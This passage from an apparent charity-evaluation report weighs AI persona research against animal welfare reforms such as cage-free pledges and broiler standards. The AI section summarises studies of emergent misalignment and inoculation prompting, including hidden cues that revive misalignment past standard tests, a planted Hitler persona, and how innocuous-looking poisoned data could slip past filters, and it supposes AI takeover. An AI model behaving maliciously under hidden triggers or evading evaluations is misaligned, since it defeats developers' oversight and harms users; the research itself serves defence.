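| Insecure code that users requested for legitimate purposes | GPT-4.1 | Question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

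Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. The last row also qualifies the earlier comparison, because the legitimate request had hidden some misalignment in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. In another test, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisoned fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

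Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when told to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI", although being told this had no such effect on the original model. The researchers also trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, hidden among 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31 per cent of replies when asked their name in the formatting of the 90 answers. Inoculated models almost never did, but the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers put the training instruction back. Sometimes the models also claimed to be Hitler when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character.

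In companies' reinforcement learning, unlike in these tests, a model learns from its own answers. When researchers used the exact training instruction, 11.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's replies to the standard questions were misaligned after it had trained on its own inoculated answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after it had trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 also no longer became misaligned in response to similar instructions. The method therefore seems safer in conditions closer to Anthropic's, but results were less consistent in other models.

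This is the best available evidence that this work could cause complacency. A company that ran only the standard questions would conclude that it had solved the problem, and might release a model that turned malicious in some unusual context. Nobody has shown that a company made this mistake. The researchers who developed the method also helped expose its limits. Tan and colleagues reported in their first paper that an instruction as innocent as "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back, and Tan co-wrote the 2026 study, which appeared about six months later.

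Outside evaluators could fairly easily check whether a fix has made a company complacent. They could test a released model with cues drawn from its training data, compare the results with what the company reported, and ask whether the company cut back other tests after adopting the fix.

### What each finding lets people do

The discovery of emergent misalignment is mainly a warning. It gives developers a reason to inspect training data they might have thought harmless, which, if anything, slows them down.

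Inoculation prompting is harder to judge because it both reduces malicious behaviour and makes training easier. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) note that better supervision of training can be "expensive or infeasible". They found that their version reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of the abilities they wanted. A company whose models have learned to cheat on their practice problems could add a sentence to the prompts and continue training instead of repairing the problems.

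Which effect matters more depends on what the company would have done without the method. If it would have released the model anyway, inoculation makes that model less malicious. If it would have held the model back until it had fixed the training, inoculation brings the release forward and may leave some hidden misalignment in place. The charity can't allow the first use and prevent the second, because both involve adding the same sentence to a prompt.

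The findings could also help someone who wants a malicious model, though perhaps not much, since that person could simply train a model on cruel text instead of insecure code. The results are more useful for sabotage. Woodruff's data about taste contained nothing harmful, so someone who wanted to corrupt a company's model might get similar data past a filter for harmful content. The work on cues shows that such corruption could survive the usual tests. Soligo et al. identified a pattern inside a model that corresponds to general misalignment and proposed using it to detect and reduce the problem, but someone with access to the model's internals might also be able to strengthen that pattern.

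The defensive value still seems larger. Companies train many models on huge amounts of data that nobody has fully read, so each model could become misaligned by accident, while sabotage requires someone with the motive and the access. Developers also need to know about hidden cues before they can test for them. If a saboteur's data turned up in a real training set and resembled published examples, that would be a reason to restrict future examples.

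### How far a small team can change the pace of AI

The pace of AI depends mainly on how much computing power, money and skilled labour companies put into it. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people worldwide work on making the most advanced models more capable, and that ten persona researchers accidentally contribute as much as ten of those workers. That would be like adding 0.2 per cent to the workforce. If progress sped up in proportion, a year's worth would arrive less than a day early. The effect would probably be smaller, because adding researchers doesn't add computing power.

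This way of counting could mislead if one easily adopted method spreads to every company. In that case, it is better to ask how much longer the companies would have waited for the method without the charity. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues both published versions in October 2025, and Tan and colleagues also cite a third group studying a similar technique for reinforcement learning. The shared title suggests that the teams knew of each other's work, so the dates don't prove that each would have succeeded alone. But the charity probably brought the idea forward by weeks or months rather than years. A company would gain that much time only if misbehaviour was what held its models back.

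Even so, the charity's small size doesn't settle whether its work helps, since its intended effect is small too. Suppose a year of extra preparation would lower the chance of a suffering catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. A week would then lower it by about 2 in a million, the same as the grant's whole intended effect in the earlier example, so a finding that brought advanced AI forward by a week would cancel that benefit. The loss would be smaller if the finding sped up only one company by a week. This estimate also assumes that people would use the extra time well.

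For persona research, I would put the acceleration effect below the benefit

 of less malicious models, because other groups were close to the same method and companies had many other reasons to release their models. That is a judgement and not a measurement. Someone could check part of it by asking staff at AI companies whether a particular fix had changed a release date or let a training run continue. Nobody can check the rest, because no one can observe how fast AI would have developed without the research.

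### When an almost aligned AI is worse than an indifferent one

According to the near-miss argument, an AI system has to represent what people care about before it can get those things badly wrong. Brian Tomasik gives a simplified example called SignFlip in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI system contains a perfect description of human values, but an error makes it minimise them instead of maximising them. The system would then fill the galaxies it could reach with whatever people consider worst. The same error in a system built to make paperclips would produce a universe without paperclips.

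His other example, MisconfiguredMinds, involves no such reversal. People ask an AI system to create as many happy beings as possible, but its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of beings with depression or schizophrenia. Each would suffer far less than a victim in SignFlip, because the suffering is a by-product, not the goal.

Small errors of this kind happen between people. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to reply that a suspicious email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

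*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) suggests that an AI system could end up partly aligned if it learns its values from human history, because it might give too much weight to values that once justified suffering. Some Victorian doctors, for example, opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) adds that the builders might want an AI system to punish a group they hate, as when religious fundamentalists want to punish sinners.

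Tomasik gives a calculation to show why this should especially worry people who care about suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that could physically exist. Building concern about suffering into an AI system could at best prevent that millionth. But if doing so creates a 2 in a million chance of SignFlip, it adds two millionths in expectation and does more harm than good. Someone who wants to create happiness doesn't face the same problem, because there is little happiness to lose and a great deal to gain.

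Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and its result depends entirely on the default figure, which is a guess. If the default were a thousandth, the chance of SignFlip would have to exceed 1 in 1,000. He also distinguishes writing such concern into an AI system from spreading it among people. He suspects that spreading it is quite positive, at least among people who could research these questions.

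The argument implies that alignment research first raises the risk of a near miss and then lowers it. Without any such research, an AI system would not aim at human values at all, so it could not narrowly miss them. Perfect research would prevent any miss, so the risk is greatest somewhere in between. How much this matters depends on how severe a near miss would be. For illustration, if an indifferent AI causes 10 units of suffering and a fully aligned one causes 1, a near miss is worse than indifference only if it causes more than 10.

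| Alignment research | Chance of an indifferent AI | Chance of a near miss | Chance of full alignment | Expected suffering if a near miss causes 100 units | If it causes 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Some | 60% | 30% | 10% | 36.1 | 7.6 |
| A great deal | 5% | 5% | 90% | 6.4 | 1.65 |

A moderate amount of research more than triples the expected suffering if a near miss causes 100 units, while each step of research reduces it if a near miss causes 5. Moderate research breaks even at 13 units, so a near miss would need to be only about a third worse than indifference for the research to do harm.

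Tomasik doubts that near misses, in which an AI is only slightly misaligned, are worse overall. An AI with roughly human values might avoid the worst agonies, while a paperclip maker would have no reason not to simulate animals being eaten alive if that was useful. Many near-miss systems might also misunderstand sentience and create fewer sentient beings. He thinks only outcomes close to SignFlip, in which an AI pursues the opposite of human values, might be bad enough to change this conclusion, even if they are very unlikely.

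SignFlip assumes an AI system with an explicit formula for human values, which language models don't have. Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to a sign flip that anyone has observed. A model that has learned to be a kind assistant has also learned what an unkind one would be like, and some narrow training was enough to push it towards being unkind. The resulting model was unpleasant in many ways but wasn't trying to maximise suffering, so it only partly resembles a sign flip. Still, this suggests that persona research addresses the most dangerous kind of near miss, unlike research that makes models understand human values in more detail.

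Sotala and Gloor propose safeguards with the same purpose. A developer could give an AI system a modest fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. Or, following a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the developer could avoid writing a complete description of human values into the system, so that reversing its goals would not make it pursue anything worse than death. The fallback goal could itself backfire, because a system whose goal was to reduce suffering would be open to extortion.

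Researchers could test one of the assumptions behind Tomasik's curve, though nobody can find out where we are on it. They could train several models with increasing amounts of instruction in human values, then give each the same harmful fine-tuning and see which became the most malicious. If the models with the most instruction did, that would support the near-miss argument for systems like today's. If they resisted the harmful training, the argument would be much weaker for those systems, though it might still apply to systems with a different design.

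### Whether preventing extinction prevents suffering

Much of AI safety aims to stop AI systems from killing everyone or taking control. People who prioritize reducing suffering disagree about whether this is desirable, because a planet without life would contain no suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one star lived in torment, that would be 10^16 beings, over a million times the number of people alive today.

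Sotala and Gloor also give reasons to expect such victims. Competition can force people to give up things they value, and anxious or unhappy workers might be more productive than happy ones. Better technology would let sadists keep their victims alive indefinitely. Many things have to go right for a life to go well, and psychologists have found that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones.

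However, hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, so meat grown from cells could end factory farming if it became cheaper than meat from animals. Sotala and Gloor expect general alignment research to reduce suffering risks, because most people would want an aligned superintelligence to prevent such outcomes. An aligned superintelligence could stop the competition and cruelty that make a long future look frightening.

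Much of the disagreement comes from treating extinction and AI takeover as one risk. If a pandemic killed everyone, nobody from Earth would settle space. If a misaligned AI system killed everyone, it might settle space itself, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that settlement by humans or by AI could produce vast suffering. Suppose human settlement would contain 10 units of suffering. Shifting 1 percentage point of probability from the pandemic to human settlement would then add 0.1 units of expected suffering. Shifting it from AI settlement to human settlement would reduce expected suffering if the AI's future were worse. If AI settlement would contain 30 units, the shift would prevent 0.2 units, but if it would contain 5, the shift would add 0.05.

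A may be larger. Humans evolved to feel empathy, but an AI system in sole control would not need it. The system might build worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to direct behaviour. Sotala and Gloor add that such workers might feel fear without joy, since joy seems to help build skills and friendships that wouldn't serve the system's goals. The system might also rerun the evolution of life in simulations, including all the suffering of wild animals.

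Other reasons favour a larger H. People want to punish their enemies, and Tomasik points out that many Christians and Muslims have believed that eternal torture is just. If an AI system gave every living person a planet or galaxy to rule as they liked, some would almost certainly use it for torture. A human civilisation would also probably create more beings that can suffer, because it values minds like its own.

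Even if human nature is not good, human settlement has the advantage that some people would object to the suffering and might persuade others to stop it, as campaigners against slavery did. A world run by an indifferent AI system might contain no one who both cared and had any power. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to think that preventing a takeover lowers expected suffering, and it doesn't resolve DiGiovanni's doubts about comparing such broad categories.

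If only suffering counts, allowing human extinction seems better than preventing it, provided no successor follows. Few people who put suffering first act on that conclusion. Most moral views would reject it, the deaths would involve terrible suffering, and a movement that seemed to welcome human extinction would lose the allies it needs. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for projects that lower the risk of extinction or of extreme suffering without raising the other risk. Persona research seems to be such a project, because a malicious AI system would be a disaster for people worried about either risk.

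Claims about the total effect of preventing extinction are the hardest to check in this dispute, since nobody will ever see both futures. Research on which kinds of system can suffer could still change the estimate of A. If it found evidence that simple programs cannot suffer, settlement by an indifferent AI system would look less dangerous, and the case that preventing a takeover reduces suffering would be weaker. Evidence that simple programs can suffer would strengthen that case.

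## How well the effects of animal welfare reforms can be observed

Funders can learn far more about the results of a campaign for hens than about the results of research on AI. Government statisticians count the hens that live outside cages, and veterinary scientists examine their bones. But a campaign works through several steps: a company promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, it keeps its promise, farmers change their barns, the hens' lives change, and total suffering falls. Each step is measured differently, and the measurements are weaker for the later steps.

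### Promises and purchases

More than 1,000 cage-free pledges, about 40 per cent of the world's total, were due in 2025. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64 per cent of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of research on corporate campaigns. The figure for pledges due in 2024 was 93 per cent, so companies must have fulfilled less than 64 per cent of those due in 2025 itself.

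The figures available a year earlier looked better. The campaign group The Humane League announced that fulfilment of pledges with 2024 deadlines had risen from 89 to 92 per cent (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). That figure was accurate, but it left out the largest group of pledges because their deadline hadn't arrived.

A pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Advocacy groups check the company's published reports, ask its suppliers or use outside audits. Of these, the company's own reports are the weakest evidence. The global fulfillment rate also counts each pledge once, however many eggs the company buys. Kroger, a major American grocery chain, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*, but that failure lowers the rate no more than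 a small café chain's would.

Companies also choose what to measure. Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a release from animal advocates, compares ten international companies that had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. The hotel group IHG reports the share of its hotels that meet the commitment, which was 99.2 per cent in the United States and zero in Greater China. Marriott reports the share of its egg spending that goes to cage-free eggs, which was about 91 per cent at the American hotels it manages and 59 per cent at those in Greater China. Because cage-free eggs cost more, their share of spending is higher than their share of eggs. If they cost twice as much in China, 59 per cent of spending would buy 42 per cent of the eggs.

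None of the ten companies had confirmed meeting its commitment in Asia by early November 2026. Unilever reported 100 per cent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but 7 per cent in Asia and Oceania, a figure from 2023, and said it would end its global commitment. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) reports that some American food manufacturers, including Land O'Lakes, have quietly removed their pledges. A fulfilment rate that counted only current pledges would rise each time a company removed an unmet one, though no hens would be better off.

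Egg credits, a newer complication, let a company pay for cage-free production elsewhere while it keeps using ordinary eggs. The Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of animal protection groups, counted the travel retailer Lagardère as fully cage-free although credits covered 38 per cent of its Asian supply. A credit could help as many hens as buying cage-free eggs does, but an auditor who visited the retailer's suppliers wouldn't find those hens. The auditor would also have to check that the farmer who sold the credit hadn't already planned to keep hens without cages.

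It is harder to establish whether campaigns cause the pledges. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge found in 2018 that many companies announced pledges soon after campaigns had targeted them, and that pledges stopped when campaigns did. This is good circumstantial evidence. Faunalytics points out that better evidence would require a database showing which companies advocates approached, when and with what tactics, and the movement doesn't have one.

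### Counting hens instead of promises

Flock figures avoid most of these problems. A study of 44 countries over 13 years, described by Faunalytics, found that each new corporate pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in cage-free housing, after controlling for legislation. If the relationship is linear, 100 pledges would correspond to a rise of 3.5 points. But companies may find it easier to make pledges where farmers are already going cage-free, so some of the causation could run the other way.

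The US Department of Agriculture estimates how many hens laying eggs for human consumption live in each kind of housing. The figures in the table come from its *Egg Markets Overview* (2026).

| Date | Caged hens (millions) | Cage-free hens (millions) | Cage-free share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 256.1 | 37.3 | 12.7% |
| End of 2023 | 197.7 | 123.9 | 38.5% |
| End of 2024 | 190.7 | 120.2 | 38.7% |
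| End of 2025 | 166.0 | 140.5 | 45.8% |
| March 2026 | 169.4 | 146.4 | 46.4% |

The cage-free share of hens has changed a lot since 2015, but the share alone can mislead. It rose during 2024 even though the number of cage-free hens fell by 3.7 million, because the number of caged hens fell by 7 million. Disease can raise the share without any farm converting to cage-free housing. In the first three months of 2026, farmers lost 13 million caged hens and 2.2 million cage-free hens to bird flu and its control.

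The number of caged hens fell by about 87 million between 2015 and March 2026, while the number of cage-free hens rose by 109 million. The national flock grew by about 22 million, so not every added cage-free hen replaced a caged one. Ten states have also banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from them, so campaigners can't attribute the whole change to corporate pledges.

USDA (2026) estimated, from data supplied by industry cooperators and other sources, that the cage-free flock had reached 148.8 million hens by July 2026. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) put the whole table-egg flock at 312 million on 1 July, so nearly 48 per cent of hens were cage-free. One researcher had estimated that 75 per cent would need to be cage-free by 2025 for American companies to meet their pledges. The shortfall is harder to see in individual companies' announcements.

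In the European Union, 64.3 per cent of laying hens were outside cages in 2025, according to DG AGRI (2026), the European Commission's agriculture department. That figure is based on the maximum capacity of farms, not the number of birds present, and several countries supplied older data. The remaining hens live in "enriched" cages, which give them more room than the battery cages the EU banned in 2012. Worldwide, about 16 per cent of hens are cage-free.

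The label "cage-free" covers several kinds of housing. About 71 per cent of America's cage-free hens live indoors in barns or aviaries, and relatively few live on pasture. The official figures don't include how crowded a barn is or how many of its hens are injured.

### Broken bones and deaths

An aviary is a barn with several levels of platforms and perches. A hen there can walk, flap her wings, scratch the floor and lay in a nest, which a battery cage prevents. She can also fall, and the bone most at risk is the keel, the ridge along the breastbone that anchors her flight muscles.

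Lindsay Wilkins and colleagues examined 67 British flocks in *Influence of housing system and design on bone strength and keel bone fractures in laying hens* (2011). Broken keels were least common in furnished (also called enriched) cages, where about 36 per cent of hens had them, compared with more than 80 per cent in systems with perches at several heights. The caged hens had weaker bones, probably because they exercised less, but they had fewer chances to crash into anything.

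*Keel bone fractures in Danish laying hens* (2021), by Ida Thøfner and colleagues, found a smaller difference. The team dissected 4,794 hens from 40 flocks at the end of their laying lives. The share of hens with fractures ranged from 53 to 100 per cent in cage-free flocks and from 50 to 98 per cent in enriched cages. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement between studies, since feeling the bone through the skin misses fractures that a dissection or an X-ray would reveal. Neither study compared aviaries with old-style battery cages, where most caged hens outside Europe still live. On present evidence, cage-free housing may well cause more fractures, especially in barns with high perches, and a campaign that asks only for cages to be removed does nothing to prevent them.

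Deaths are easier to count. In 2017 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, reported evidence that more hens died in aviaries than in cages, which worried supporters of the reforms. *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso, 2021), the largest later study, pooled data from 6,040 commercial flocks with 176 million hens in 16 countries. It found that each year of experience with aviaries since 2000 was associated with a fall of 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points in the share of hens that died during the laying period. It found no difference in death rates between caged and cage-free systems in recent years.

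This suggests that the early deaths came partly from farmers learning to manage a new kind of barn. Farmers in countries that are only now leaving cages may have to learn the same things, so more of their birds may die for a time. The data are observational, so better breeds or feed could explain some of the improvement, and farms that keep and share good records may lose fewer birds than others. Still, commercial records largely resolved a specific doubt about a reform within a few years of it being raised.

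### Counting hours of pain

Bones and deaths have to go on the same scale as benefits such as having a nest before anyone can say whether a hen is better off. The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research organisation that two authors of the mortality study lead, uses time in pain as that scale. Its researchers sort pain into four intensities:

- **Annoying** pain is unpleasant, but an animal can ignore it most of the time.
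- **Hurtful** pain interferes with what the animal wants to do, though the animal can still be distracted from it.
- **Disabling** pain dominates the animal's attention and leaves little or no room for enjoyment.
- **Excruciating** pain is so severe that animals and people can't normally bear it even briefly.

For each harm, the researchers divide the experience into phases, such as a fresh fracture and its healing. They estimate how long each phase lasts and how likely the pain is to be at each intensity. Then they multiply the results by the share of animals affected and add up the harms over a lifetime.

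A simplified example with invented numbers shows how hours of pain can be estimated. Suppose a broken keel hurts for 50 hours while fresh, with a 60 per cent chance at any time that the pain is disabling, and for another 400 hours while it heals, with a 10 per cent chance. Each fracture then causes an expected 30 + 40 = 70 hours of disabling pain. If 80 per cent of aviary hens and 50 per cent of caged hens have a fracture, the average is 56 hours per aviary hen and 35 per caged hen. Moving a hen from a cage to an aviary therefore adds an average of 21 hours of disabling pain from fractures.

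Suppose a caged hen lays 300 eggs and spends an hour before each one looking for a nest that isn't there. If half of that time is disabling, moving her to an aviary prevents 150 hours of disabling suffering and adds 21, sparing her 129 hours overall. If only 5 per cent is disabling, the move prevents 15 hours and adds 21, so she is worse off by 6 hours. The move leaves her better off only if the share is above 7 per cent.

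Researchers can X-ray a hen's bones, count her eggs and film her search for a nest, but they can't directly observe how intense her distress is. Some experiments provide indirect evidence. Mohammed Nasr and colleagues found in *Do laying hens with keel bone fractures experience pain?* (2012) that hens with fractures came to prefer a place where they had been given a painkiller, while hens without fractures did not. Other researchers have found that hens about to lay will push through heavy doors to reach a nest. These results are good evidence that fractures hurt and that nests matter to hens, but turning them into a percentage of disabling hours takes expert judgement.

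The Institute's full account covers many more harms than this example, including infections and the inability to forage or move about. The Institute concludes that a hen in an aviary instead of a battery cage avoids, on average, at least 275 hours of disabling pain, 2,313 hours of hurtful pain and 4,645 hours of annoying pain during her laying life. Because all three totals fall, a reader who accepts them doesn't need to decide how many hours of annoying pain equal an hour of disabling pain. The differences are large enough that a considerable error about fractures would not reverse them. An error about frustration could reverse them more easily, because the same judgement applies to every day of a hen's life.

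### The Better Chicken Commitment

The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies to give chickens raised for meat more space, enrich their housing, slaughter them more humanely, use slower-growing breeds and let an outside body check the results. When Faunalytics looked in February 2026, companies had met 6 per cent of the commitments due by 2025, and 76 per cent had not publicly reported any progress. More than 350 further commitments were due in 2026.

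The pledge count probably understates what has changed for these birds. Many British companies have given their chickens more space and better conditions but have resisted changing the breed, which costs more. The count treats a company that meets four of the five requirements as having fulfilled nothing, so it leaves out any improvement for that company's birds. No one has good figures for how many American chickens live under the full standard. In the Netherlands, the whole industry has reached a standard that goes beyond the Commitment, apparently because farmers, processors and shops changed together.

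Breed matters because fast-growing birds become so heavy that many go lame or develop heart trouble. A slower-growing bird has fewer of these problems but lives longer before slaughter, perhaps eight weeks instead of six, so she has more time in which to suffer from whatever remains. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimated the change per bird, with a range for each intensity:

| Intensity | Pain prevented per bird | Range |
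|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 25 seconds | 5 to 45 seconds |
| Disabling | 33 hours | 13 to 53 hours |
| Hurtful | 79 hours | −99 to 260 hours |

In the worst case within the table's ranges, a bird kept under the reforms would suffer 13 fewer hours of disabling pain but 99 more hours of hurtful pain. This would be an improvement only if an hour of disabling pain is more than about eight times as bad as an hour of hurtful pain. I think it probably is, given how the Institute defines the two, but that is a value judgement that studies of chickens can't settle.

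Chicken that meets the standard also costs 6 to 22 per cent more to produce, and each extra dollar per kilogram spares animals between 15 and 100 hours of intense pain, according to Faunalytics. Even at 15 hours, the direct benefit is cheap, but some people won't pay the higher price.

### Higher prices and smaller animals

American producers say cage-free eggs cost at least 8 to 19 per cent more to produce. In one survey that Faunalytics describes, 55 per cent of American shoppers said they would pay nothing extra for them. If a reform raises prices, some people will buy other food instead. Replacing chicken with beef uses fewer animals, because a cow provides far more meat than a chicken, but replacing chicken with shrimp or small fish can use many more.

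*What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* (DiGiovanni, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary reform for chickens. The reform might reduce each chicken's suffering by 30 per cent, or by only 5 per cent. It might also add between 0.5 and 25 per cent of a year of suffering among farmed fish and shrimp for every year of chicken suffering it affects. The high figure partly reflects how many days a farmed fish spends in captivity.

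| Suffering removed from chickens | Suffering added to fish and shrimp | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 29.5% less |
| 30% | 25% | 5% less |
| 5% | 0.5% | 4.5% less |
| 5% | 25% | 20% more |

DiGiovanni gives the first and last rows, and the middle two follow from his figures. The reform helps in three of the four cases, and the average across them is a 4.75 per cent reduction in suffering. He would reject that average, as he did in his model of AI control, because its weights are arbitrary. He chose these numbers to show how an estimate can flip and doesn't claim to have measured them. He adds in a footnote that it may be possible to get robust evidence on substitution.

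In his example, the reform is good whenever it removes more suffering from chickens than it adds to other animals. If a study showed that the added suffering was below 5 per cent, the reform would be good under every estimate in his range.

The high figure requires several things to happen together. For example, a reform might raise the price of chicken by 10 per cent, and people might buy 5 per cent less of it. They might replace a fifth of that chicken with farmed fish and shrimp, which might take 20 times as many animal-years of farming to produce the same amount of food. If a year on a fish farm were as bad as a year in a chicken barn, the added suffering would be 5% × 0.2 × 20, or 20 per cent. If it were a tenth as bad, the figure would be 2 per cent. There would also be 5 per cent fewer chickens on farms, which should be counted as a benefit. Economists can estimate the price change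 and the substitution from shopping records. How bad a fish's year is compared with a chicken's is much less certain, and the result depends on it just as strongly.

### Displaced farms, donors and wild insects

A reform can also move suffering elsewhere or add to it. Stopping a factory farm from opening may only increase imports from farms with worse conditions. A subsidy that makes a humane method more profitable may lead farmers to raise more animals. If people buy fewer farmed fish, fishing boats may catch more wild ones. Researchers can look for the first two effects in trade and production records, though they would struggle to separate a small reform's effect from everything else that changes prices.

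Donations can shift in a similar way. If one donor fills a charity's funding gap, another donor may give instead to a second charity whose projects might do harm. Some philanthropists call this funging. It is almost impossible to observe because nobody keeps records of gifts donors decided not to make.

Wild invertebrates such as insects are the most numerous animals that reforms may affect. If meat production uses less land, wild plants and insects may take over the land farmers stop using. Some people who put suffering first think most of these animals have bad lives because most die young, so more insects would mean more suffering. DiGiovanni considers the loss of pasture the clearest case of this. The effect of abandoning cropland is less clear, because it also spares insects painful deaths from pesticides.

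This doubt applies differently to each reform. A campaign against beef could free a lot of pasture. Slower-growing chickens need more feed and land than ordinary ones, so the Better Chicken Commitment might have the opposite effect and reduce insect numbers, at least if people eat as much chicken as before. Cage-free housing should change farmland use much less than a shift away from beef would.

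Suppose a reform adds 10,000 wild insects for each hen it helps. If an insect's suffering counts for a millionth as much as a hen's, the insects together add 1 per cent of one hen's suffering. If it counts for a thousandth, they add as much suffering as ten hens experience. Ecologists could improve the estimate of how many insects are added by counting them. How much an insect's suffering counts depends on whether insects feel anything and how strongly. Even if researchers settled that, they would still have to find out whether an insect's life is bad overall.

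### Reforms that could survive these doubts

DiGiovanni proposes three conditions for a reform to be better than doing nothing despite such uncertainty. He sets aside the far future when applying them, so they concern near-term effects on animals.

The reform's benefits have to outweigh all the harms that deserve equal weight in the decision, including indirect ones. Someone campaigning for hens who sets aside distant effects on digital minds still has to count the harm to fish that shoppers might buy next week because of the reform.

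The verdict on an intervention must not depend on an arbitrary estimate. One warning sign is that the verdict depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger. For example, genetic engineering might remove wild animals' capacity for pain, but success without serious side effects is so unlikely that nobody can say whether it is more likely than a disaster. Another warning sign is that the verdict changes with which past campaigns are used for comparison. In one example, aggressive campaigning has worked in 15 per cent of all animal campaigns and backfired in 5 per cent, but in the few campaigns for small animals it has worked in 5 per cent and backfired in 10 per cent. Someone planning an aggressive campaign for insects could reach opposite conclusions depending on which record they used.

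The reform must also hold up against problems that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni recommends projects that lead to benefits in a few simple steps, produce results that people can test directly, and can be changed or stopped. Paying farmers to use less painful pesticides meets these criteria better than trying to make society care about more kinds of animals, since nobody controls how people will act on their new concern. He is suspicious of the argument that a kinder society will one day make up for any harm that present reforms do to wild animals, because the harm would come soon, while the remedy would come much later and depend on events that are harder to foresee.

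To show how this could affect a choice, he imagines a charity that could either improve conditions on existing farms or stop new ones from opening. Past reforms have caused unexpected harm, such as injuries in cage-free barns, whereas animals that are never born can't suffer on a farm. If the reform could do anything from 1 unit of harm to 1 unit of good, and stopping new farms does half a unit of good, he leans towards stopping the farms. He assumes here that neither project affects other species. His own warning about imports makes the choice less clear.

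His tentative favourite is humane slaughter for farmed invertebrates, or research into it. Farming them uses little land and kills very many animals per calorie, so if the reform raised prices, people would mostly switch to eating larger animals, and fewer animals would suffer. Killing insects faster, for instance by grinding them, seems clearly better for them and is unlikely to make farms more efficient. He still worries about funging, and about how an insect's welfare compares with a larger animal's.

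Cage-free reforms meet these conditions fairly well. They affect hens through only a few steps, most of which auditors and veterinarians can check. Their weakest points are the judgement about how bad frustration is in a cage, where the evidence strongly favours reform, and the switch to smaller animals, where there is little evidence.

### Whether this is too much caution

One commenter on DiGiovanni's essay described, and disagreed with, the common complaint that this kind of scrutiny is nitpicking. On this view, it can leave advocates with no advice except to do nothing while animals go on suffering in cages. DiGiovanni's list of conditions partly answers this complaint by identifying projects people could fund. But Vinding's objection to the maximality rule applies here too, since one speculative figure for shrimp could block a reform that would help millions of hens.

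Other critics accept the risk of backfire and say that people should act on their best guess and spend more on research if that guess could easily change. They add that if farms do reduce suffering by taking land from insects, there are presumably far more efficient ways to help insects than keeping farms open, and animal advocates should look for them. DiGiovanni agrees that research is worthwhile when the answer can be found, but he thinks it has little value when a reform's effect depends on facts that nobody can find out in time.

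*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, an essay replying to DiGiovanni, accepts that precise estimates of total welfare can't justify an action when people are unaware of so much. It argues that people should start from the reasons for a particular action, because they understand its immediate effect and perhaps one further response. They could then justify freeing a hen from a cage without a theory of insect minds. But if shoppers respond to higher egg prices by buying shrimp, that is one further response, so the argument gives a reason to ignore effects on wild insects but not on shrimp.

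A thought experiment from the same debate also makes it harder to ignore the insects. A friend who resells goods offers you $20 if you agree to share her profit or loss at the end of the month, which could be anything from a $1,000 gain to a $1,000 loss, and you have no idea which. Otherwise, she will give you $1 and nothing else. Taking the $20 and ignoring the rest feels reckless to many people, because the part they would ignore is close at hand and up to fifty times larger. An advocate who ignores the insects may be making a similar choice. One reply is that helping animals isn't a single bet, since advocates learn from each reform and can choose better next time. That is convincing for prices and bones, where advocates can observe the results, but much less so for the welfare of insects.

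### What further data could settle

More evidence would help with some of these doubts much more than others.

| Question | Evidence that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies buy the eggs they promised? | Audited purchases by number of eggs, in every region | Whether they would have changed without a campaign |
| Do aviary hens break more bones or die sooner? | X-rays and death records from randomly chosen farms, including battery-cage farms | How much each fracture hurts |
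| Do shoppers switch to fish and shrimp? | Shopping records from places that ban caged eggs and from similar places that don't | How a fish's suffering compares with a hen's |
| Does production move elsewhere? | Trade and farm records before and after a reform | The effect of a reform too small to show up in them |
| Do wild insects increase? | Land-use records and insect counts | Whether insects suffer, and whether their lives are good or bad |

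A study of shopping records would be the best first step in finding out whether cage-free laws lead people to replace eggs with fish and shrimp. American states have adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare what people buy on either side of a state border before and after egg prices rise. If the study found that people hardly switch, that would remove the main near-term worry about cage-free reforms without any need to compare suffering across species. If it found a large switch, advocates could campaign for better treatment of farmed fish and shrimp at the same time, or pay part of farmers' costs so that prices rise less.

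## How well the effects of pain relief can be observed

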